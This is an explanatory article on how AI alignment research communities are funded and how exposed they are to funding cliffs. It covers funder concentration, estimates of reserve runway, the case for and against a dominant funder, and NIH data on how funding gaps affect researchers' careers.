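# Funding cliffs and dependence on a single funder in alignment research communities

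## How alignment research communities are funded, and by whom

A funding cliff is a sharp fall in the money available to a research group or field, either at a planned end date or without warning. Any science can suffer one, but small AI alignment research communities are more exposed than most because many began with one programme or one rich backer and still depend on it. Single-funder dependence means that one source pays so much of a group's or field's costs that losing it would force cuts.

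Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control, including systems more capable than today's. It includes experiments on current language models and mathematical work on agents that do not exist yet. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and the training of newcomers. Most published funding figures cover that wider field because few funders report alignment separately.

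### How a programme seeds a community

Initial funding usually comes as a stipend from a training programme, which covers people's living costs for some weeks or months while they do research under a mentor. Those who want to continue then apply for their own grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey from January 2025, describes this path from two such programmes, AI Safety Camp and MATS, to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that specialised in small grants. The fund's median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025).

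Workshops then bring together people who work on the same question, and they find co-authors there. A host organisation, normally a charity, receives the grants, runs the payroll, rents the desks and applies for sums that no individual could get. The result is a seeded community, a group of researchers whom a programme brought together and whose early work it mostly paid for.

A small grant can be enough to start a research organisation. Under regranting, a funder gives selected individuals a budget from which they make grants on its behalf. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal from a platform that runs such a scheme, reports that four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to launch Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that has since won a $160 million grant.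 Another regrantor spent $7,200 so that Rob Long could study AI consciousness for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose these cases as its best results, so they are evidence of what a first grant can do, but not of how often it does so.

A newer example is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from the people in charge of them. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian non-profit, hosts the fund. The first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders last updated on 1 November. The grants averaged $16,500, a few months' pay at most.

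The organisations that fund each stage of a researcher's career can look more independent than they are. A researcher can move from a course to a stipend to a salary, each paid for by a different organisation, while all the money comes from one fortune. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, made 1,276 small grants up to November 2026, almost all of them that year. It also holds a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient, and in September it took over Coefficient's scheme for people changing careers.

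### Why unpopular agendas have little to fall back on

Many alignment researchers who lost a grant would be out of work or would have to drop their research agenda to get another job, whereas a biology professor who loses a grant usually stays employed.

Company safety teams are small and mostly work on methods that their employers can apply to current models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety staff at under 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI developers. It also roughly estimated that more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting models by optimising their output, which most of the industry funds. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and choices are in an artificial agent, has no comparable workforce and so far no product to improve.

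Most academic AI safety groups also relied on philanthropic money, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to one of the best established, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The survey's best guess for academic funding independent of philanthropic donors was about $1 million a year, but this is very uncertain, with a range from $220,000 to $64 million. Even the US National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

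Theoretical alignment research has become better funded in 2026. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million to scale up rigorous alignment research, and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Mathematical alignment work therefore has far more money than it had two years ago, and it would lose more if Coefficient stopped funding it.

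### How the money stops

Some funding programmes are fixed-term, with a set end date or budget and no promise of renewal, so grantees can foresee the end of the funding when they sign. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million in October 2023. The fund had given away most of its money by the end of 2025, and Manifund judges that it is now winding down.

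A funder can also choose to stop funding at any time, for reasons that have little to do with the grantee's work. The Future of Life Institute is not taking applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the scheme. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher three days after announcing it, because it objected to the researcher's public statements. The largest case in alignment is Good Ventures' decision in 2024 to stop funding several kinds of work.

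Or the funder itself fails, as the FTX Future Fund did in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

The harm from any of these depends heavily on a group's runway, the time it can keep operating on the money it holds and is sure to receive. A planned end to funding gives people time to build runway. A funder's bankruptcy can shorten it, since the estate may demand back grants that people have already spent. Slow decisions also shorten it. For example, by 1 November 2026 Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from two calls for proposals whose results were due that summer.

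### The main funders

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation, investigates possible grants and recommends them to Good Ventures and, increasingly, to other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name because it wanted to serve many donors, and reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and over twice that in 2025, across all its causes. Tuna and Moskovitz remain its main source of money. A grantee can lose funding if Coefficient Giving raises its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant, or if Good Ventures refuses a whole category of work, however well that work scores.

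The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 to organise the giving of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. For years it was the obvious second funder to approach. In its main 2026 round, however, Moskovitz joined as a second funder and gave $29 million of the $63 million, so nearly half of that round came from the same fortune as Good Ventures. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million of its remaining money.

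Longview Philanthropy, which received early operating support from Coefficient, mostly advises wealthy donors and directs their money. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, focuses on academic research. The OpenAI Foundation could outspend all of them. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued its 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. In June 2026 the foundation mentioned more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, a category that includes model safety, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. It offers no way to apply for AI safety funding.

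Governments began funding alignment research late, and partly with money from outside contributors. The British government's AI Security Institute announced the first grants from its Alignment Project in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications and awarded 60 grants. Its £27 million fund includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from Canadian and Australian government bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, is offering university teams one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

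These sums are large by past standards. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. It estimates 2023 funding at $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and a little over $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

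### Measuring the concentration

A list of thirteen funders sounds like safety in numbers, but a simple count treats a $4 million fund and a $1 billion fund as equals. The effective number of funders corrects for size. If funder $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the money, then

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Four equal funders give $N = 4$. One funder with 90% and ten with 1% each give $N \approx 1.2$, although there are eleven of them. When a single funder pays for everything, $N = 1$. (The sum under the line is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is.)

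Manifund gives the following amounts, in millions of dollars. The shares follow from them.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
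| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
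| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

For 2025, Coefficient's share squared is 0.522 and the squares of all the other shares add only 0.019, so $N = 1/0.541 \approx 1.85$. For 2026, the corresponding figures are 0.292 and 0.038, so $N \approx 3.0$. Coefficient more than doubled its giving, but the other funders' combined giving grew more than fivefold, partly because of newcomers such as Astralis, which pools money from over a dozen donors, and Lightcone Commons, a pooled grant round that opened in July. The field now depends less on Coefficient in relative terms, but the amount it would lose if Coefficient stopped giving has grown from about $400 million to $1 billion, which is more than the other twelve funders together expect to give.

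The 2026 figures are uncertain because they mix announced grants with hoped-for ones. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and Astralis's $100 million comes from a job advertisement. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate. Excluding that amount raises Coefficient's share to 62% and lowers $N$ to 2.4.

Some money from the same source is also listed under different names. Moskovitz's $29 million through SFF and roughly $5 million through Lightcone Commons should count as Good Ventures money when assessing whose exit would hurt. Counting them that way, along with Coefficient's billion, gives 56% and 2.9. Both corrections together give about 65% and 2.3.

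Some rows overlap, since Coefficient funds BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, but Manifund thinks this changes little. Other rows are too high. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of that fund's money went to AI, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare. Even the best documented row is uncertain. Coefficient's own 2025 figure of $351 million, which may be based on a different definition of the field, would put its share at 69% and $N$ at 2.0. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of individual grants, can't settle these questions because it also contains guesses where data is missing, and its cause labels come mostly from AI.

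The table also leaves out government programmes, safety teams inside AI companies and gifts in kind. One such gift is the computing time, "valued at $250 million", that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised to UK safety and security research over five years. Counting company teams would make the field's funding look much less concentrated, but independent groups cannot apply for the money companies spend on their own staff.

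Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting these grants entirely in the year they were awarded makes that year's funding look more concentrated than it was. It also hides the fact that the recipients would have money for a while even if Coefficient made no further grants.

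Every version of the calculation gives a result between about 1.8 and 2.0 for 2025 and between 2.3 and 3.0 for 2026. The increase seems fairly certain, but its size depends a good deal on grants that nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation has seen.

### Why a subfield can be more concentrated than the field

A funder's share of a field's total spending is an average, and funders do not spread their money evenly across a field. Suppose a field spends $100 million, of which its main funder provides $60 million. If that funder supports no work in a quarter of the field, it provides $60 million of the $75 million spent on the rest, or 80%. The excluded quarter depends entirely on smaller funders.

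In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, written in late 2024 after he helped choose grants for SFF, Benjamin Todd estimated that Good Ventures provided over 50% of philanthropic AI safety money, and often 80% of the funding of organisations that could get its money. At 80%, the effective number of funders is 1.47 if one other donor provides the rest, and at most 1.56 if many small donors do. Todd's percentages are an insider's estimates, and he doesn't show how he calculated them.

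Groups that Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, Todd guessed, and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. These included most groups doing agent foundations work, which Open Philanthropy had placed below its own bar. Such a community may depend almost completely on Tallinn and not at all on Good Ventures.

An organisation that lists several funders may still get most of its money from one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters that committed money to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, in 2025. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies entries from Coefficient's grant records, shows a single grant to FAR.AI of $28.7 million over three years, dated September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant in full, as seems likely, Coefficient supplied around nine tenths of the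 money from the five supporters.

### Donors enriched by AI companies

Charitable money from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and went public in November 2026, could change these funding proportions more than any other source. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates this money into three pools. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion more at $95 a share. The seven founders have promised 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at the offering price, though the company describes those pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable".

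None of this is alignment funding yet. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety and interpretability research in-house and use the Public Benefit Fund for other causes, possibly including the effects of AI on jobs. The employees' pool looks more promising for independent researchers because many employees know the field and the people in it. One per cent of the $76 billion in pledges and matches would be $760 million, about two fifths of what all thirteen funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

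Donations from Anthropic's IPO will not arrive quickly. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that non-profits are unwilling to count on getting money soon. Shares that go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts later, can stay there indefinitely because no rule requires a yearly payout. Coefficient Giving is already helping its grantees grow so that they can absorb a large increase in donations, but it acknowledges that it does not know how much will come or when.

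A thousand new donors from one company would not be a thousand independent funders. The formula would count them separately, but their wealth rises and falls with one share price. If they also take the same advice, they may choose the same grantees. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from March 2026, raised that worry about Coefficient in particular. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

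Some groups refuse the money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has been stricter than that. Astralis also refuses gifts from employees of the major AI companies. An organisation that judges those companies has good reason for such a rule, but the rule may prevent it from using the field's largest new source of money to broaden its own funding.

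## Models and arguments about relying on one funder

### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose an alignment research group spends $4 million a year, holds $2 million in reserve and gets 80% of its income from one funder. If that funder leaves while the group's spending and its other donations of $0.8 million a year stay the same, the group must draw $3.2 million a year from its reserve, which will run out after 7.5 months.

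The departing funder may also make an exit grant, a last grant meant to give the grantee time to adjust. With a reserve $R$, an exit grant $E$, a yearly cost $C$ and a departing funder that supplied a share $s$ of the income, the runway in years is

$$T = \frac{R + E}{sC}$$

If the main funder's share is 40%, the yearly gap is $1.6 million and the same reserve lasts 15 months. With an exit grant of $1.6 million, half a year of the main funder's usual support, the 80% group lasts 13.5 months. If that group instead cuts a quarter of its budget on the first day, it lasts only about 11 months, not counting severance pay.

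Some real exit grants have been more generous. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Research* grant page records a $150,000 exit grant, equal to a full year of funding at the old rate, to a charity that had previously received $300,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy said it was focusing less on science policy than it had expected and could not properly evaluate the charity's work. On the same terms, the example group would get $3.2 million and last 19.5 months.

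### How long a replacement takes

Coefficient Giving is fairly quick for a large funder. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, it aimed to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks and to decide about two months after receiving a full proposal, with legal checks before payment. This timeline fits within 7.5 months, but for many groups Coefficient would be the funder they had just lost.

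A grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, and the money arrives after the recommendations. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on 22 April, with recommendations due in September. A group that lost its funder in May 2026 and applied to a 2027 round on the same calendar would wait sixteen months for an answer. Of the runways above, only the 19.5-month one would be long enough. The fund also offers faster speculation grants, which most recipients get within a month of approval.

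Lightcone Commons plans a pooled round every three months. Applications close two months before recommendations, and funders then have two months to pay (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). An applicant who just misses a deadline could therefore wait seven months for money. If the 80% group waited that long, the money would arrive about two weeks before its reserve ran out.

Small grants come faster. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, although the mean over the fund's lifetime was 54 days, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). *Find funding fast*, a notice from Manifund, mentions funders who confirm in days. But at the Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant of $25,000, the group would need 128 grants a year to replace its main funder.

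If a large funder withdrew, its former grantees would apply to the same few remaining funders at once, so all these times could lengthen just when groups need the money. The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and *Reflections* acknowledges that the fund could no longer reliably answer urgent applications in time.

### What several funders change

Now suppose that any funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year (an illustration, not an estimate). A group with one funder has a 10% chance of losing everything. If four equal funders pay for the group instead, and each decides independently, the possible outcomes for a group with the same costs and reserve are:

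| Funders who leave | Income lost | Chance | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65.61% | no gap |
| 1 | 25% | 29.16% | 24 months |
| 2 | 50% | 4.86% | 12 months |
| 3 | 75% | 0.36% | 8 months |
| 4 | 100% | 0.01% | 6 months |

The expected loss is the same in both cases, at 10% of income, or $400,000 a year. The chance of ending up with less than a year's runway falls from 10% to 0.37%. But the group has a 34% chance of losing at least one funder in any year, so it has to look for new money about one year in three instead of one in ten.

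This assumes that the four funders are as reliable as the one they replace, which they may not be. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application for each round, changes its recommenders and warns that past funding does not guarantee more. Replacing one funder that has a 5% yearly chance of leaving with four that each have a 20% chance would quadruple the expected loss, though the chance of losing everything would still fall to 0.16%.

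Research on non-profits in general gives only weak guidance. Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung pooled decades of studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. Their summary in Nonprofit Quarterly, *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, reports that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. Each new source of income takes staff time and expertise, and donors may hold back if they think someone else is already paying. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which used data on 11,335 organisations from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification made their finances worse.

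But these studies mostly compare kinds of income, such as government contracts, donations and sales. An alignment group that goes from one foundation to four has not diversified in that sense. Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025) make this distinction explicit in *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*. In their random sample of 175 organisations, 74% got at least half their revenue from a single category of funder, but those that relied on foundations often worked hard to attract many of them. They acknowledge that this shows what is common rather than what works best, but it suggests that a group can specialise in foundation grants without depending on one foundation.

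### When funders leave together

The 0.01% chance of losing all four funders holds only if they leave independently. Suppose that a shock, such as a market crash or a scandal, drives all of them away one year in fifty. Each funder also has an 8.2% chance of leaving for its own reasons, which keeps its total chance of leaving at 10%. The chance of losing all four is then 2%, two hundred times as high. Adding more funders cannot bring it below 2% if the same shock affects them all.

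Funders can become linked by taking the same advice. In October 2025 Coefficient was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so a change of mind among its staff could affect many donors' grants. Lightcone Commons lets funders follow the recommendations of the same evaluators. Caleb Parikh headed two of the eight funders that Habryka listed for its first round, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund. Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant, which protects applicants from a single hostile evaluator, but not from a low opinion that the evaluators share. One funder's exit could also cause another's. Jaan Tallinn, for example, offered $10 million on condition that others put in $10 million.

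Funders that share a host, or care about the same movement's reputation, may also avoid the same controversies. The Long-Term Future Fund legally belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement for using evidence to do the most good. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the fund's outgoing head wrote that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals or for policy-related work, created legal or reputational risk for the charity, and that over time this affected which grants the head was willing to consider.

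Olson expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Their wealth would depend largely on AI shares, and Pollard describes the sector as volatile after a rise in borrowing costs and turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. A crash in AI shares could also reduce older technology fortunes and the value of cryptocurrency. It might lead AI companies to hire fewer people too, so alignment researchers could lose their grants and their best alternative jobs at the same time.

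In research at the University of Georgia, Choi found roughly the pattern this reasoning predicts. Diversified non-profits had steadier revenue in normal times, but the benefit shrank during economic downturns.

Funds can also close at the same time without a crash. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund were closing in 2026. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, would not automatically transfer its endorsement to the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, because that fund has a new team and a different scope. The timing doesn't prove a common cause. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers stepped back partly because they had other valuable work, including at Lightcone Commons.

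### Damage before the money runs out

A funding cliff can do harm as soon as people see it coming. Suppose a researcher at the 80% group needs four months to find another job. If the group has 7.5 months of money left, a cautious researcher starts looking after 3.5 months, well before a six-month grant round could lead to a decision. The people with the best outside offers can leave soonest. Once they do, the group's grant applications look weaker, which gives their colleagues a reason to leave as well. Something similar happens in a bank run, where depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to.

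Recruitment suffers for the same reason, since few people will move to another country for a job that may last seven months. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, warned in 2026 that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a more secure job instead.

Uncertainty about funding also changes the work of those who stay. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), which announced a fast grant round, described how waiting weeks or months for a decision distorts an organisation's strategy and makes small experiments harder to run, because each new idea may need its own application. Directors who are raising money have less time to do research or supervise it.

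Some of the loss is permanent because researchers leave with tacit knowledge that they gained from practice and never wrote down, such as why a line of proof failed, which odd result came from a bug, or whom to ask about an old dataset. A large team can lose one person and keep most of this knowledge. In a community of a dozen people, each departure may remove the only person who understood some part of the work, and new money a year later cannot easily restore that understanding.

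### The case for a dominant funder

Alexander Berger argues in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that early bets on neglected subjects compound. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by students linked to Stanford that later became MATS. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. A funder that has made such bets for ten years knows things that a new foundation does not. But Berger naturally chose a success, and the example doesn't show whether another funder would have backed the students.

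A large funder can also increase its grantmaking quickly. After simplifying approval for its big call for proposals, Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. A collection of small funders would have struggled to match that. But the increase partly made up for Coefficient's own delay, and when one organisation supplies most of the money, its delay holds back most of the field. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient admits that it had been slow to act on the rising value of technical safety work, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making grants independently.

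A group with one main funder also has only one main application and one set of reports to write, which in a small group leaves the director more time for research. The funder has less work too, since it doesn't have to check whether someone else is paying for the same project.

A funder that answers to one couple can back work that others would find strange or embarrassing, and Berger worries that Coefficient will be tempted to become more cautious as it takes on more donors. That freedom is an advantage of concentrated funding, but only for work the couple likes. Todd reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding several categories of work by late 2024, so the couple's independence in other areas did not help groups in those categories.

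More funders also make it easier for a harmful project to find money. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each act alone, so the most optimistic one decides. If each of four independent funders has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the project has a 19% chance of being funded. Good projects that look odd also benefit from having more funders. If each funder has a 30% chance of recognising such a project as good, having four funders instead of one raises its chance of funding from 30% to 76%.

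Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, takes the curse seriously but thinks it is a reason to have a handful of large professional funders that share their assessments, since a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. That seems right for the worst projects. But funders that share every assessment will start to agree, and the 76% depends on their judging separately. They would do better to share evidence of possible harm and keep their opinions of merely unpromising projects to themselves.

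### The case against

Lewars, who advises wealthy donors and runs a fund, warns readers about his conflict of interest. He considers funding too concentrated if no other funder could become a grantee's main supporter after the existing one left. Another funder might be able to support a single group like the one in the runway example, which needs $3.2 million a year, about a twentieth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round gave in 2026. If ten such groups lost their funder together, they would need $32 million a year, which is half of that round and more than the $15–25 million that Lightcone Commons expected to distribute in its first round.

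When no other funder could step in, one programme officer can come close to deciding whether an organisation survives. Even an excellent officer may lack time or have a blind spot. The same team also has to judge both $100,000 grants to new projects and $100 million grants to large ones, which call for different speeds and attitudes to risk.

Dependence also changes what people propose. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" The question is sometimes harmless, since a good funder's opinion is worth having. But researchers may drop ideas that the funder would have liked, or that another funder should have supported. Grant records can't be used to measure how often this happens, because researchers never submit these ideas as proposals.

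Lewars also doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so new donations might go unspent. Coefficient's plans for AI safety are evidence against this as a general rule, since it expects to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Even if it succeeds, faster growth makes the concentration of funding worse.

Coefficient Giving accepts much of the case for more funders. In October 2025, it wrote that AI safety philanthropy was concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. It pointed to good projects outside Good Ventures' scope, such as some conservative policy groups, and to European groups that benefit from visibly European donors. Many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source. It also argued that the field was short of money, since philanthropists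 had spent about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety.

Coefficient estimated that, for these reasons, it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was trying to recruit donors at the time and did not show a calculation, but a funder has little reason to invent the claim that its main partner's money does less good than other people's. Part of the gap exists because Good Ventures turns down some good projects, so the estimate partly reflects what the field loses by relying on one couple's preferences.

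### When a community should end

Some research communities should not be rescued when their funding ends, because the money and researchers' time spent on a weak agenda could go to a better one. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, makes this argument about forecasting, which he thinks has absorbed a lot of charitable money without proving very useful. He was once the top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold, so he was arguing against a skill that had brought him status.

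The argument is sound if the funder leaves because the work is weak. But a funder's bankruptcy is not evidence about the quality of the research, and Open Philanthropy stopped funding Future of Research without judging its work. Funders that do judge the work can still be wrong, particularly about theoretical alignment research, which may go years without a result that an outsider can check. If each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agenda, one dominant funder will end it 20% of the time. Four independent funders would all reject it only 0.16% of the time, though more bad agendas would also get funded.

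A funder can be right to end a program but handle the ending badly. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals on AI for forecasting on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, its *Request for Proposals* page had a notice that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the submitted projects than it had announced. Someone who agrees with Abramovitch about forecasting could still wish the applicants had known this before they wrote their proposals.

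## What career data show about who leaves after a funding gap

The best evidence on how funding gaps affect researchers' careers comes from biomedicine in the US, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the dominant funder. Congress appropriated $48.7 billion to the NIH for 2026. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years and provides enough money to run an independent laboratory. To continue after that, a scientist must win a renewal. Some renewals arrive late because Congress has not passed a budget or the NIH is waiting to see which other projects will need money.

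A late renewal is much milder than losing a funder. But late renewals are common, and many similar laboratories get their money on time, so economists can compare people who went through a funding gap with people who did not.

### What a late renewal does to people's jobs

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked universities' payment records to US earnings, tax and census data to follow the staff and students paid from NIH R01 grants, as well as the professors in charge. It defined an interruption as a gap of more than 30 days between the end of one R01 period and the start of the next. The comparison group worked in laboratories whose R01s also came up for renewal but had no gap that long. The NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, so the results cover delayed renewals and don't directly show what happens when a laboratory loses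 its R01 for good.

People leave laboratories all the time, so a simple count of departures would blame the gap for too much. Tham and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the interrupted group:

$$\text{effect} = \Delta_{\text{interrupted}} - \Delta_{\text{comparison}}$$

In laboratories with a single R01, the share of people not working in the United States rose by about 8 percentage points in the comparison group and about 11 points in the interrupted group. The estimated effect is therefore 3 points, which means a group of 100 people would lose about three more than it would have lost anyway. Tham and colleagues call this a 40% increase because 3 is about 40% of 8, not because 40% of the staff left.

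Someone "not working in the US" could be unemployed, retired or in a good job abroad, so Tham and colleagues looked for these people in the 2020 census and in publication records. About half of the people the gap pushed out of work in the US appear to have left the country permanently. Those who left were 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so most had probably not just moved their research to a foreign university. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD).

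People who kept working in the United States after the gap also earned 20% less than colleagues with continuous funding. Earnings fell most among trainees and other staff who were not professors. Tham and colleagues found little sign of these effects in laboratories with more than one R01.

The main weakness is that the NIH does not choose at random which grants to delay. If it renews its preferred projects first, some of the interrupted laboratories may already have been weaker, and their staff may have had worse prospects. Comparing changes instead of levels removes differences between laboratories that stay constant over time, but it does not account for a laboratory's gradual decline.

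### What happens inside the laboratory

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used the same 30-day definition to study laboratory spending. The data came from 31 universities and covered the year before each grant expired and the year after. The comparison group was again laboratories whose R01s were renewed on time, and Tham analysed laboratories with one R01 separately from those with several.

| | One R01 | Several R01s |
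|---|---|---|
| Renewals studied | 356 | 693 |
| Of these, interrupted | 72 | 165 |
| Median number of employees | 4 | 8 |
| Median spending in the first month studied | $17,100 | $40,200 |
| Effect on total spending | 52% lower over 16 months | stable |
| Effect on number of people paid, month after expiry | 87% lower | 22% lower |
| Effect on the laboratory head's publications | none detected | none detected |

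In the laboratories with one R01, spending began to fall behind the comparison group about three months before the grant expired. Part of that early difference probably comes from higher spending in the comparison group, since the NIH lets scientists who know that a renewal is coming spend some of it up to 90 days early. At the lowest point, the interrupted laboratories were spending 96% less. They caught up about nine months after the grant expired.

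The universities' records show whether a person was still paid from a research grant, not whether they had lost their job. Some people who left grant payrolls had moved to teaching posts or were paid from the university's own money. A year after the expiry date, postdoctoral-level researchers from interrupted laboratories with one R01 were 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 points for research staff. By then the NIH had renewed all the grants.

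A university administrator told Tham that emergency university funds were easier to get for essentials such as live animals than for people. A scientist short of money might therefore be advised to shrink the laboratory. Graduate students could look for another supervisor or teach, but postdocs would have to find a new job.

Across more than 22,000 renewals, Tham found that interruptions had no detectable effect on how many papers laboratory heads published or how often other scientists cited them. Tham suggests that laboratory heads may have used the time to write, that universities may have covered part of the gap, and that papers appear so long after the work that a few bad months are hard to detect in yearly counts. However, this result covers only people who kept their laboratories. Tham and colleagues later found that the people whom the gap pushed out of work published far less. A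 funder that judged the harm of a delay by its grantees' papers would miss most of it, because it falls mainly on people not named on the grant.

Funders also have some control over how much of their uncertainty they pass on. In the 1996 fiscal year, when the federal government shut down twice, more than 40% of renewed projects at the National Cancer Institute had an interruption. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another NIH institute, the figure was just over 10%. Both faced the same shutdowns but managed their budgets differently.

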